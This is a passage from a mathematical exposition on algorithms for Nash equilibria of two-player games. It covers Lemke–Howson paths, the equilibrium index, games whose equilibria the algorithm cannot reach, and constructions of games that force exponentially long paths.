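When the path continues to negative λ, nondegeneracy of the game no longer guarantees that it remains a curve. To see this, we can add a row to the example that gives the row player 2 in column 4 and 4 in column 5, and gives the column player a different payoff in each column. This row is never a best response, so the game remains nondegenerate. With a bonus on row 2, the continued path reaches λ = −1/2 and y = (1/2, 1/2), where rows 1 and 3, the new row, and row 2 with its bonus all give a payoff of 3. Because of this four-way tie, the solutions there form a two-dimensional region instead of a curve. Lemke–Howson visits only points with λ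 ≥ 0, so it never reaches this tie. A randomly drawn g avoids such ties, but it is then no longer a bonus on one strategy.

In a degenerate game, Lemke–Howson needs a lexicographic rule to break ties. In experiments on game trees, von Stengel and colleagues often had to compare many columns of the table to break a tie, and sometimes all the relevant ones. They conclude that exact arithmetic is mandatory. For the global Newton method, a random g removes ties along the path but not those already in the game at λ = 0.

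For two players, both methods can be exact because their paths are piecewise linear. In practice, the global Newton programs are numerical because they are written for any number of players. The program in the game theory package Gambit takes 100 steps by default between support changes and runs a Newton correction after every three steps to reduce the accumulated error.

The number of players makes the largest difference. A large bonus on one strategy determines what one player does. With two players, the other then only needs a best response, so the start is easy to compute. With three, the other two still have a game to play against each other, and the start is an equilibrium of that game. In 1971, Joachim Rosenmüller and Wilson independently extended Lemke–Howson to more players with a recursive procedure. It fixes the strategies of all players but one, finds that player's best response,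 then releases the other players one at a time, following a path to an equilibrium after each release. The paths are curved, and Herings and Peeters consider the procedure unsuitable for computation as it stands. Govindan and Wilson avoid the recursion by giving every player a bonus, so that each has a dominant strategy at the start.

### Lemke–Howson paths that curve

Curved paths can also occur with two players if the strategy sets are curved. Ickstadt and colleagues extended Lemke–Howson to semidefinite games, where a strategy is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are nonnegative and sum to 1, like the density matrices that describe quantum states. Diagonal strategies are ordinary mixed strategies, so bimatrix games are a special case. Payoffs are still linear in each player's strategy.

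Let the matrix X be a player's strategy, and let W be the matrix of shortfalls, equal to the best payoff times the identity matrix minus the payoff matrix. The best-response condition becomes XW = 0. X and W then have common eigenvectors, and for each of these, X or W has eigenvalue zero. This replaces the condition that each pure strategy is unplayed or a best response. Unlike the pure strategies, the eigenvectors can rotate along the path, so there is no fixed list of m + n labels to track.

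One of their examples has a row player with two ordinary strategies and a column player who chooses a 2 × 2 matrix Y with entries y₁₁, y₁₂ and y₂₂. The row player gets 1 from row 1 and 2 + 0.4y₁₂ from row 2. The column player gets 2y₁₁ + y₂₂ against row 1 and 0.2y₁₂ more against row 2. With a large bonus on row 1, the row player chooses row 1 and the column player chooses y₁₁ = 1. When the bonus falls to 1, the two rows tie and the row player begins to mix.

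In a bimatrix game, the column player would now stay put until another column became as good. Here, every small increase in the probability x₂ of row 2 changes the best Y a little:

y₁₂ = d / √(1 + 4d²), with d = x₂/10.

Both strategies therefore move together along a curve until row 1 drops out. The path ends at the equilibrium with row 2, y₁₂ = √26/52 ≈ 0.098 and y₁₁ ≈ 0.990, which is irrational although all payoffs in the game are rational. Ickstadt and colleagues also add their bonus to the off-diagonal payoff entries, and this bonus falls from 1 to about 0.869 on the curve. A bonus that does not depend on Y, as in Lemke–Howson, must equal 1 + 0.4y₁₂ and would rise to about 1.039 on the same curve, so a reversal occurs even in this small game.

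The example shows that several features of Lemke–Howson depend on the path having straight pieces. Without them, the players no longer take turns, the result need not be rational, and a ratio test between linear expressions cannot locate the next corner. The corners become event points, where an additional eigenvalue reaches zero. Several branches of solutions can meet there, and some of them leave the strategy sets. Ickstadt and colleagues describe the branches with Puiseux series, which are power series with fractional exponents, and use them to select the branch that continues the path. They defer the details of a numerical implementation to later work.

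Other features remain despite the curvature. A large bonus still gives a simple starting point, and a general fixed-point theorem still guarantees a connected set of solutions from that point to an equilibrium of the original game. If the game is nondegenerate, the path is smooth between event points. Generic games still have a finite, odd number of equilibria, although the number can be larger. For example, a 2 × 2 game in which both players receive 1 for matching choices and 0 otherwise has three equilibria, while a semidefinite version that also rewards matching off-diagonal entries strongly enough has five.

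Nondegeneracy is a stronger requirement in semidefinite games than in bimatrix games. In a bimatrix game, limiting the number of pure best responses is enough, because the linear equations then have isolated solutions. The corresponding condition on matrix ranks is not enough in a semidefinite game. For example, if each player's payoff is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of X and Y, the rank condition holds, but every pair of identical rank-one matrices is an equilibrium. Ickstadt and colleagues therefore also require the equations XW = 0 and their counterpart for the column player to have only finitely many solutions.

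## Which equilibria a path can and cannot reach

In the example, no Lemke–Howson path from the artificial equilibrium leads to the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2, whichever label is dropped first. The global Newton path reaches it, but only after passing through another equilibrium. The reason is the index, a sign that Shapley assigned in 1974 to every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game.

### The index of an equilibrium

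Suppose that both players use k strategies in an equilibrium, and let A′ and B′ be the k × k blocks of A and B that belong to these strategies. If the best payoffs are positive, as for the best-response polytopes, the index is

(−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · sign(det A′ · det B′).

In the example, this gives:

| Equilibrium | k | det A′ | det B′ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Rows 1 and 2, both columns | 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
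| Rows 2 and 3, both columns | 2 | 12 | −12 | +1 |

Every pure equilibrium has index +1, because its two blocks are single positive numbers. The index depends only on the payoffs of the strategies played in the equilibrium, so adding a strategy that is not a best response there does not change the index.

The index also determines which way λ is moving when a global Newton path reaches the equilibrium. With two players, det DF at the equilibrium has the same sign as the index, so λ falls through 0 at an equilibrium with index +1 and rises through 0 at one with index −1.

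### Why the two ends of a path have opposite signs

In *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, von Stengel (2021) uses determinants to show that a Lemke–Howson path has a direction and that its endpoints have opposite index. The proof uses only one fact about the edges of a polytope.

Each inequality of P and Q can be written as a · z ≤ b, where z = (x, y) and a is a vector with m + n entries. In the example, x₁ ≥ 0 becomes −x₁ ≤ 0 and has the vector (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), while 3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1 has the vector (0, 0, 0, 3, 3). Both inequalities have label 1. At a completely labeled pair, exactly one inequality per label holds with equality. The vectors of these inequalities form a square matrix whose row k is the vector for label k. The determinant of this matrix is not zero. The index is the sign of the determinant if m + n is odd, as in the example, and the opposite sign if m + n is even.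 At the artificial equilibrium the matrix is minus the identity, so the index is always −1.

A pivot moves along an edge in direction d. The inequality with vector a stops holding with equality, and the one with vector a′ starts to. The other rows of the matrix stay the same and are perpendicular to d, because their inequalities hold with equality along the whole edge. If a′ replaces a in the same row, the determinants before and after the pivot are therefore c(a · d) and c(a′ · d), with the same number c. Along the edge, a · z decreases from its limit, so a · d is negative, and a′ · z increases to its limit, so a′ · d is positive. Every pivot therefore flips the sign of the determinant.

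Let k be the missing label. The first pivot replaces the vector in row k with a new one. If the new vector has label j, the matrix now has two vectors with that label, the new one in row k and the old one in row j. Exchanging them flips the sign back and moves the old vector to row k, where the next pivot removes it. This continues until a pivot brings in a vector with label k, which is already in the right row and needs no exchange. A path with r pivots therefore has r − 1 exchanges, which makes 2r − 1 sign changes, an odd number.

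For missing label 2 in the example, the determinants are:

| Step | Label picked up | After the pivot | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | −1 | |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | 24 | −24 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | −72 |
| 4 | 2 | 144 | not needed |

The determinant is negative before every pivot and positive after it. Someone who has only a single pair from the middle of a path can therefore find the way forward without knowing where the path began. Two vectors in the pair have the duplicate label, and the next pivot drops the one that makes the determinant negative when it occupies row 2.

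### One more plus than minus

Each path joins an end with index −1 to an end with index +1, so equally many completely labeled pairs have index −1 as have index +1. One of those with index −1 is the artificial equilibrium. A nondegenerate game therefore has one more equilibrium with index +1 than with index −1, and the indices of its equilibria sum to +1. This is stronger than the theorem that the number of equilibria is odd, because it also shows that a game with 2p + 1 equilibria has exactly p + 1 with index +1.

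Lemke–Howson, started at the artificial equilibrium, can therefore end only at an equilibrium with index +1. The same holds for the first equilibrium on a generic global Newton path, because λ must be falling when it first reaches 0. Kontogiannis and colleagues describe a third procedure with this property, which follows the logit equilibria of a game. Logit players choose better strategies more often but make errors. When they ignore payoffs entirely, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play all strategies equally often, and its index is +1. The curve that starts there ends, as the errors vanish, at a Nash equilibrium with index +1.

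In degenerate games the index belongs to a connected set of equilibria instead of a single point. In the degenerate version of the example, the equilibria on row 3 form such a set, and its index is +1 because the other two equilibria have index +1 and −1. In *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games*, Von Schemde shows how to construct a two-player game with a connected set of equilibria whose index is any chosen integer. Balthasar gives an algorithm for computing the index of such a set as a sum over its extreme points.

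### Restarting from an equilibrium

Each run starts and ends at equilibria of opposite index. The first run starts at the artificial equilibrium, which has index −1, so it cannot end at another equilibrium with index −1. A second run, started from the equilibrium already found, may reach one, or it may return to the artificial equilibrium.

Varga (2012), in *Finding all equilibria reachable by Lemke-Howson*, a project note for Gambit, describes a simple way to exploit this. Suppose label j leads from the artificial equilibrium to E, and label k leads from it to a different equilibrium F. Then dropping k at E leads to a new equilibrium, of index −1, because the paths for k join the completely labeled pairs two by two and already join the artificial equilibrium to F. A program can drop each label in turn at every equilibrium it finds, until no new ones appear. Varga calls this a normally fast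 way to find many equilibria of a large game.

The method finds all equilibria of some games, including the example. In the n × n game in which both payoff matrices are the identity matrix, every nonempty set of strategies is the common support of exactly one equilibrium. Dropping a label of strategy k takes two pivots, which add k to both supports if it is missing and remove it otherwise. Restarts therefore reach all 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, although this takes exponential time.

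### Wilson's game

Restarts do not always work. Shapley's 1974 paper contains a 3 × 3 game that it attributes to Robert Wilson, and Theobald (2007), in *Enumerating the Nash Equilibria of Rank 1-Games*, reproduces its payoffs:

| | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is symmetric, and both players use the same mixture in each of its three equilibria:

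| Equilibrium | Each player's mixture | Payoffs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | (0, 0, 1) | 1, 1 | +1 |
| On two strategies | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2, 2 | −1 |
| On all three | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 1, 1 | +1 |

With label 3 missing, the row player chooses row 3. Column 6 is the best response to row 3, and row 3 is the best response to column 6, so the algorithm stops after two steps at this pure equilibrium. With label 1 missing, it goes to row 1, then column 6, then row 3. With label 2 missing, it goes to row 2, column 4, the mixture (0, 1/4, 3/4), column 6 and then row 3. By symmetry, the column labels lead to the same equilibrium.

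So all six labels join the artificial equilibrium to the pure one, and dropping any label at the pure equilibrium leads back to the artificial one. The other two equilibria are joined only to each other, by all six labels. The algorithm also cannot change the missing label partway along a path, since a pair that lacks label 1 is not on a path for any other label. Lemke–Howson therefore finds only the pure equilibrium, however one combines the labels, and misses the one that gives both players twice the payoff.

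The first run cannot find the equilibrium on two strategies because that equilibrium does not have index +1. The algorithm also misses the equilibrium on all three strategies, even though that one has index +1. An index of +1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an equilibrium to be at the end of a first run.

### Theobald's game

Wilson's game has no special structure, so one might hope that all equilibria are within reach in simpler games. A common measure of simplicity is the rank of A + B. In a zero-sum game A + B is zero and the rank is 0, and if the game is also nondegenerate, it has only one equilibrium. Rank 1 is the next case. Theobald modified an example by Aggarwal to obtain a 2 × 2 game of rank 1:

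| | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −28, 10 | −18, 30 |
| Row 2 | −8, 20 | −23, 15 |

The two players' payoffs sum to −18 and 12 in row 1 and to 12 and −8 in row 2, so each row of sums is a multiple of the other. The game has two pure equilibria, row 1 with column 4 and row 2 with column 3, and a mixed one in which each player uses the first strategy with probability 1/5. Theobald follows the paths for all four labels and finds that none leads to the mixed equilibrium. This also follows from the index, without following any path, because the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one must therefore have index −1.

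Unlike in Wilson's game, a restart succeeds in this game. Dropping label 1 or 4 first leads to the first pure equilibrium, and dropping label 2 or 3 leads to the second. Dropping label 2 at the first pure equilibrium then leads to the mixed one. Theobald shows that adding a constant to one column of A can reduce the rank of a game without changing its equilibria. This turns Wilson's game into a game of rank 2 in which restarts still cannot reach the same equilibria. Theobald left open whether restarts can also fail in a game of rank 1.

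### More equilibria than labels

Lemke–Howson can find at most m + n equilibria by running once from the artificial equilibrium for each label, but large games can have many more. The 20 × 20 game in which both payoff matrices are the identity has 1,048,575 equilibria, and the 524,288 whose supports have an odd number of strategies have index +1. The runs for the 40 labels reach only the 20 pure equilibria, with two labels leading to each.

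Some games have more equilibria than this, but the largest possible number is known only for small games. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2025) proved in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* that a nondegenerate 5 × 5 game has at most 31. This settled the last open case of Quint and Shubik's conjecture that the maximum for n × n games is 2ⁿ − 1. Von Stengel's first counterexample, from 1999, is a 6 × 6 game with 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63. Of these, 38 have index +1. First runs with the game's 12 labels can reach at most 12 of them, so at least 26 are not the end of any first run. In von Stengel's larger games, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with n but there are only 2n labels, so the share of equilibria that first runs can find shrinks toward zero.

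The proof for 5 × 5 games uses the index. Suppose that an edge of P joins two vertices x and x′ that belong to equilibria (x, y) and (x′, y′). The vertices x and x′ differ in a single label, so y and y′ do too. Dropping the label that x has and x′ lacks moves x to x′ and then y to y′, so the two equilibria are the ends of a two-step Lemke–Howson path and have opposite index. The three vertices of a triangular face therefore cannot all belong to equilibria, since two of them would have the same index. More generally, counting the artificial equilibrium, the vertices with index +1 and those with index −1 form two equally large sets, and no edge joins two vertices in the same set. Ickstadt and his coauthors used a computer to bound the size of two such sets in each of the 159,375 types of five-dimensional polytopes with ten facets in which any two facets meet. The remaining polytopes needed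 a separate argument.

### A freer choice of start

The global Newton method allows a freer choice of bonuses, which helps in Wilson's game. If row 2 gets a bonus of 10λ, column 5 a bonus of 11λ and column 6 a bonus of 10λ, the players use row 2 and column 5 when λ is large.

| λ | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| falls to 1/10 | row 2 | column 5 |
| stays at 1/10 | moves to (7/10, 3/10, 0) | column 5 |
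| falls to 1/40 | moves to (27/40, 13/40, 0) | moves to (0, 1/4, 3/4) |
| stays at 1/40 | moves to (1/40, 13/40, 26/40) | (0, 1/4, 3/4) |
| falls to 0 | moves to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | moves to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) |

The program stops at the equilibrium that uses all three strategies, which no sequence of Lemke–Howson runs can find. If the program continues, λ falls to −1/20, then rises through 0 at the equilibrium where both players get 2. It then rises to 1/11, falls to 1/34, rises to 1/10 and falls through 0 at the pure equilibrium. The path therefore visits all three equilibria, with indices +1, −1 and +1 in that order.

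The van den Elzen–Talman algorithm, which starts from a pair of mixed strategies chosen by the user, can also follow the first part of this path. One such starting pair is p = (9/20, 7/20, 4/20) for the row player and q = (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the column player. Against q, row 2 earns 10/20 more than each of the other two rows. Against p, columns 5 and 6 earn 11/20 and 10/20 more than column 4, respectively. These differences are in the same proportion as the bonuses above, so the algorithm passes through the same equilibria of the games with bonuses and ends at the same equilibrium.

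Every equilibrium with index +1 might therefore be the end of a van den Elzen–Talman path from some starting pair. Whether this is true is relevant to a concept from the theory of equilibrium selection.

### Sustainable equilibria

Game theorists have long looked for reasons to regard some equilibria as more plausible than others. Roger Myerson proposed one criterion, which Josef Hofbauer made precise. An equilibrium is sustainable if adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it can make it the only equilibrium. An inferior reply is a strategy that would earn a player less than the equilibrium payoff against the other player's equilibrium strategy.

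In the example, the row player gets 4 in the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3, while row 1 earns 3 against the column player's mixture. Deleting row 1 leaves a 2 × 2 game in which the best responses cycle from row 2 to column 5 to row 3 to column 4 and back to row 2. The mixed equilibrium is the only equilibrium of that game, so it is sustainable. The pure equilibrium is sustainable too, because column 5 is an inferior reply to row 1. Deleting column 5 leaves the column player with only column 4, and row 1 is the best response to it.

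The equilibrium on rows 1 and 2 is not sustainable, meaning that no addition or deletion of inferior replies makes it the only equilibrium. Deleting row 3, for example, leaves a game with three equilibria. No such change can succeed because the equilibrium's index stays at −1, and the only equilibrium of a nondegenerate game must have index +1.

Hofbauer conjectured that the converse also holds, so that every equilibrium with index +1 is sustainable. This is much harder to prove, because one has to add strategies that eliminate all the other equilibria without creating new ones. Von Schemde proved it for nondegenerate bimatrix games by representing the game as a simplex divided into labeled regions. Equilibria are the points where all the row player's labels meet, and the index is the orientation of the regions around such a point. The proof redraws the division so that the chosen equilibrium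 is the only one left, then finds strategies to add for the column player that approximately produce this division. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) extends the equivalence to a generic class of games with any finite number of players.

The index also matters in theories where players adjust their strategies over time. Kontogiannis and colleagues cite a 2000 result by DeMichelis and Germano that, for a broad class of such dynamics, an isolated equilibrium can attract all nearby play only if its index is +1. An index of +1 does not guarantee this.

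### Equilibria that no prior selects

The starting pair of the van den Elzen–Talman algorithm corresponds to the prior of Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure. For almost every prior, the procedure selects an equilibrium with index +1, which is sustainable. If every sustainable equilibrium were also the outcome of some prior, the tracing procedure and sustainability would allow the same equilibria in a two-player game.

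Balthasar proved in 2008 that there is a generic class of bimatrix games with an equilibrium of index +1 that the van den Elzen–Talman algorithm cannot reach from any starting pair. Because the class is generic, the result does not depend on a coincidence in the payoffs. The equilibrium can be made unique by adding strategies, so this property does not guarantee that the algorithm can reach it.

Balthasar's proof applies only to bonuses that equal the payoffs against some pair of mixed strategies, the prior. The global Newton method also allows other bonuses, so an equilibrium that no prior selects could still be the first one on some global Newton path. The result leaves open whether every equilibrium with index +1 has a bonus vector that leads to it.

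## Games built to make the paths exponentially long

The exponential upper bound on the length of a Lemke–Howson path does not prove that any path is long. For the simplex algorithm, Victor Klee and George Minty answered the corresponding question in 1972 by constructing linear programs on which one common pivot rule takes exponentially many steps. Lemke–Howson has no choice of pivot rule, but it does allow a choice of missing label. A program could follow the paths for all m + n labels in parallel and stop when the first one ends, taking at most m + n times as many steps as the shortest path. A convincing example therefore needs a long path for every label.

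Savani and von Stengel announced such games in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game* (2004) and published the construction with proofs in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (2006). For every even d, they describe a d × d game in which the length of even the shortest of the 2d paths grows at least like 1.43ᵈ. Older hard examples for Lemke's algorithm, which came from linear programs, could not be adapted because a single edge joins the two ends of their long path on a cube-shaped polytope, so another label would lead to the solution almost at once.

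### Vertices as strings of bits

Proving something about an exponentially long path requires polytopes whose vertices have a simple description in every dimension, and dual cyclic polytopes have this property. The cyclic polytope used here is the smallest convex body containing 2d chosen points on the moment curve, which consists of the points (t, t², …, tᵈ). Its dual has one facet (a face of dimension d − 1) for each of the 2d points and one vertex for each facet of the original. Each vertex of the dual lies on exactly d facets, and a string of 2d bits describes it, with a 1 in position k if the vertex lies on facet k.

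David Gale worked out in 1963 which strings occur. The hyperplane through any d chosen points meets the moment curve where a polynomial of degree d is zero, so it meets the curve only at those points, and the curve crosses it at each one. The chosen points span a facet of the cyclic polytope exactly when all the other points lie on one side of the hyperplane, so any two unchosen points must have an even number of chosen points between them. Since ones mark the chosen points, every run of ones between two zeros has even length. For d = 4, the string 01101100 represents a vertex and 01011100 does not. If d is even, the string can be read as a ring, so a run may continue from the last position to the first.

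The condition also determines the edges. Moving along an edge removes one 1 and adds another. The removed 1 leaves an even part and an odd part of its run, and the new 1 goes just past the far end of the odd part. For example, removing the 1 in position 4 of 01111000 leaves an even part in positions 2 and 3 and an odd part in position 5, so the new 1 goes in position 6 and the next vertex is 01101100.

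### The labels and the single equilibrium

In the Savani–von Stengel games, both P and Q are dual cyclic polytopes, and the difficulty comes entirely from the labels. The facets of P have the labels 1 to 2d in order. The facets of Q have the same labels with neighbors swapped in pairs, except that 1 and d stay in place. For d = 4, the order in Q is 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7.

The path starts at the pair of vertices where P's string is d ones followed by d zeros and Q's string is the reverse. A change of coordinates moves these vertices to the origins of P and Q and turns the facets that meet there into the constraints x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The coefficients of the other constraints are then the payoffs. The number of digits in the payoffs is polynomial in d, so a path with exponentially many steps in d is also exponentially long in the size of the input.

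These games have only one equilibrium. Label d is in position d of both polytopes, so in a completely labeled pair exactly one of the two strings has a 1 there. Suppose it is Q's. If Q also has a 1 in position d + 1, which carries label d + 2, then P has a 0 in position d + 2. P's position d + 1 is now between two zeros, so it must also be 0. Q must therefore have label d + 1, which is in its position d + 2. So Q's run of ones through position d extends to the right in pairs, and by the same argument it extends to the left in pairs, as far as position 2. This gives the run an odd length, which is impossible unless it also includes position 1. The run cannot reach position 1 around the right end, because that would take more than d ones. Q's string is therefore d ones followed by d zeros, and both players use all their strategies. If P has the 1 in position d, the same reasoning leads to the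 artificial equilibrium.

All 2d paths start at the same point and end at the same equilibrium. Each path has at least 2d steps, because each step brings at most one new strategy into use.

### A path of twenty steps

For d = 4 and missing label 1, the whole path fits in a table. Odd-numbered steps move P and even-numbered steps move Q.

| Steps | P | Label dropped, picked up | Q | Label dropped, picked up |
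|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11110000 | | 00001111 | |
| 1, 2 | 01111000 | 1, 5 | 00011011 | 5, 4 |
| 3, 4 | 01101100 | 4, 6 | 00110011 | 6, 2 |
| 5, 6 | 00111100 | 2, 4 | 01100011 | 4, 3 |
| 7, 8 | 00011110 | 3, 7 | 01100110 | 7, 5 |
| 9, 10 | 00110110 | 5, 3 | 00110110 | 3, 4 |
| 11, 12 | 01100110 | 4, 2 | 00011110 | 2, 6 |
| 13, 14 | 01100011 | 6, 8 | 00111100 | 8, 2 |
| 15, 16 | 00110011 | 2, 4 | 01101100 | 4, 3 |
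| 17, 18 | 00011011 | 3, 5 | 01111000 | 5, 4 |
| 19, 20 | 00001111 | 4, 6 | 11110000 | 6, 1 |

A 0 in one of P's first four positions means that the row player uses the corresponding row. The row player starts using row 4 in step 3, stops in step 5, starts again in step 11, stops again in step 15, and uses it from step 19 to the end. This kind of repetition makes the paths long. The path is also symmetric, because reading the table from the bottom up with P and Q exchanged gives the same table.

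### Why the lengths are Fibonacci numbers

The path for d = 6 and missing label 1 has 88 steps, with the 20-step path in the middle. Steps 35 to 54 repeat the table above, with each string reversed, then a 0 added in front and 110 at the end. The first string of P, 11110000, becomes 000001111110. The extra bits do not disturb the smaller path, because none of its steps moves a 1 across the place where they are inserted. The full path starts with 33 steps and a connecting step, and after the middle part it ends with another connecting step and the same 33 steps in reverse, with P and Q exchanged.

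Those 33 steps also occur in another path of the game, the one with missing label 2d, if one leaves out its first step and its last two. They contain copies of the smaller path too. To count everything, let a(d) be the number of vertex pairs on the path for label 1, b(d) the number on its first part (the 33 steps when d = 6), and c(d) the number on the rest. Savani and von Stengel prove that

b(d) = a(d−2) + c(d−2), c(d) = a(d−2) + b(d), a(d) = b(d) + c(d).

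For d = 2, the three numbers b, c and a are 2, 3 and 5. The equations give 8, 13 and 21 for d = 4, and 34, 55 and 89 for d = 6. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so these are Fibonacci numbers. The path for label 1 has one step fewer than it has vertex pairs, so its length is 4, 20 and 88 steps for d = 2, 4 and 6. The path for label 2d has b(d) + 2 steps.

The ratio of successive Fibonacci numbers approaches the golden ratio φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. Raising d by 2 moves three places along the sequence and so multiplies the path length by about φ³ ≈ 4.24. The longest paths therefore grow like φ^(3d/2), or about 2.06ᵈ.

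Some labels give much shorter paths. If k is an even row label from 2 to d − 2, the path consists of two label-1 paths in succession, one from the k × k game and one from the (d−k) × (d−k) game. With d = 10 and k = 4, the length is 20 + 88 = 108. Odd row labels between 1 and d give the same lengths as their even neighbors, and the paths for column labels split in a similar way. The shortest path comes from splitting the game in the middle, so it is about twice as long as the longest path in a game of half the size. Its length grows like φ^(3d/4), or about 1.43ᵈ.

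Savani lists the path lengths for every label up to d = 10. The last column of this extract gives the upper limit set by the number of vertices of P and Q.

| d | Labels 1 and d | Label 2d | Shortest path | Labels with the shortest path | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | all | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2, 3 | 38 |
| 6 | 88 | 36 | 16 | 9, 10 | 222 |
| 8 | 376 | 146 | 40 | 4, 5 | 1,318 |
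| 10 | 1,596 | 612 | 68 | 15, 16 | 8,006 |

For d = 20, the formulas give 2,178,308 steps for the worst label but only 3,192 for the best, which a computer can handle easily. At d = 100, however, even the best label needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ pivots, or four months at a billion pivots per second. Odd dimensions need no separate construction, since one can take the next smaller game and give each player an extra strategy that is always worse than another.

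### A game that one linear system solves

For d = 6, Savani and von Stengel give a version with small integers. The columns have the labels 7 to 12.

| | Column 7 | Column 8 | Column 9 | Column 10 | Column 11 | Column 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −180, 72 | 72, 36 | −333, 17 | 297, −3 | −153, −36 | 270, −153 |
| Row 2 | −30, −180 | 17, −81 | −33, −30 | 42, 20 | −3, 90 | 20, 270 |
| Row 3 | −81, 297 | 36, 126 | −126, 42 | 126, −33 | −36, −126 | 90, −333 |
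| Row 4 | 90, −333 | −36, −126 | 126, −33 | −126, 42 | 36, 126 | −81, 297 |
| Row 5 | 20, 270 | −3, 90 | 42, 20 | −33, −30 | 17, −81 | −30, −180 |
| Row 6 | 270, −153 | −153, −36 | 297, −3 | −333, 17 | 72, 36 | −180, 72 |

Lemke–Howson takes 88 steps on this game when label 1 is missing and 16 when label 9 is missing. The game has a single equilibrium, but reordering the rows of A while leaving B unchanged turns it into von Stengel's 6 × 6 game, which has 75 equilibria.

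The integers come from a curve built from sines and cosines, which, like the ordinary moment curve, produces cyclic polytopes. The moment curve gives payoffs that differ so much in size that rounding errors spoil the pivots in floating-point arithmetic. Savani and von Stengel left open how to find well-behaved payoffs in higher dimensions.

Support enumeration can solve such a game easily. Both players use all six strategies in the equilibrium, so the method finds it as soon as it tries the full supports. Making all six rows equally good gives the column player's mixture (1/6, 1/30, 3/10, 3/10, 1/30, 1/6), and making all six columns equally good gives the row player's mixture (1/30, 1/6, 3/10, 3/10, 1/6, 1/30). Each player's expected payoff is 3/2. The calculation takes a modest amount of algebra and works for every square game in the family, including the 100 × 100 one.

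### Hiding the support

Savani and von Stengel answered the objection with d × 2d games, made from the same kind of polytopes and a similar labeling. In every equilibrium the row player uses all d rows and the column player uses d of the 2d columns. If the column player's support is written as a string of 2d bits, with a 1 for each column used, the equilibrium supports are exactly the strings that contain d ones and are built from the blocks 00, 11 and 0110. For d = 2 these are 1100, 0011 and 0110.

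The number of such strings grows like 2.414ᵈ/√d, and the number of possible supports of size d grows like 4ᵈ/√d. For d = 10, 1,683 of the 184,756 possible supports are equilibrium supports. Shuffling the columns at random hides the blocks, and an algorithm that tests supports of size d in random order then needs about 110 attempts on average for d = 10. In general it needs about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ attempts, or about 17,000 for d = 20.

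The extra columns do not shorten the Lemke–Howson paths. For labels of rows and half of the columns, the path is as long as for the corresponding label in the square game. For the other columns, it is one step longer than the longest path in the square game. With d = 10, the shortest path still has 68 steps, and ten of the 30 labels lead to paths of 1,597 steps.

The 2006 article makes the stronger claim that, after the shuffle, no order of testing beats any other on average, even for an algorithm that knows which supports belonged to equilibria before the shuffle. Savani's thesis gives a counterexample with d = 2. A random order needs 1.75 attempts on average, but an algorithm that derives its second and third guesses from the first by exchanging one column needs only 1.69. Savani leaves open whether such tricks could reduce the number of attempts to a polynomial, but considers it unlikely.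 The proof therefore justifies only the claim that testing supports in random order takes exponentially many attempts on average.

An algorithm designed for this construction can do far better, even when the shuffle is unknown. Savani describes d special pivots in P that reveal which columns were neighbors before the shuffle, which is enough to find an equilibrium. If the rows are shuffled too, 2d + 1 pivots are enough. These pivots are useless for other games. Vertex enumeration, a third general method, should also be slow here, because every equilibrium is at least d edges away from the origin in both polytopes and exponentially many vertices are about as close. However, nobody has analyzed it on these games, and there are many ways to enumerate vertices.

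### Morris's paths and imitation games

Walter Morris had already constructed exponentially long paths on dual cyclic polytopes in 1994, though without games in mind. He used a single polytope with 2d facets, on which each label from 1 to d appears twice, and dropped labels by the usual rule. For games, this is the version of Lemke–Howson that finds a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game. For d = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the longest paths have 3, 7, 17, 41 and 99 vertices. Each number is twice the previous one plus the one before that, so the longest paths grow like (1 + √2)^(d/2), or about 1.55ᵈ. The shortest paths grow like 1.25ᵈ.

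The ordinary Lemke–Howson algorithm, which gives each player separate labels, takes two or three steps on the corresponding symmetric games to reach an equilibrium in which the players use different strategies. These paths therefore at first seemed useless as evidence about bimatrix games.

Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky found a way around this after the 2004 report. In an imitation game, the row player has an arbitrary square payoff matrix C and the column player has the identity matrix, so the column player wants only to match the row player's choice. In any equilibrium (x, y), the column player uses only columns that match the row player's most likely rows, so the support of y lies within the support of x. Every row in the support of x is a best response to y, so y is a best response to itself, and (y, y) is an equilibrium of the symmetric game with payoff matrix C.

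The paths match as well. In the earlier game of chicken, where C has the rows (2, 2) and (4, 1), the symmetric algorithm with label 1 missing went from the origin to (1/4, 0) and then to (1/6, 1/3). In the imitation game, the row player first moves to row 1, and the column player follows with column 1, which corresponds to the point (1/4, 0) of Q. Row 2 is now the best response, so the row player shifts toward it until both rows are equally likely, which makes both columns equally good for the column player. The column player then moves to (1/3, 2/3), which corresponds to (1/6, 1/3), and row 1 becomes a best response again. The column player's two moves are the two steps of the symmetric algorithm, and the row player moves once before each of them.

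Morris's polytopes thus give bimatrix games whose Lemke–Howson paths are exponentially long for every label, and the proof is shorter than the one that uses two polytopes. Like the square games above, these games have a single equilibrium with full supports, which support enumeration finds immediately.

### Unit vector games

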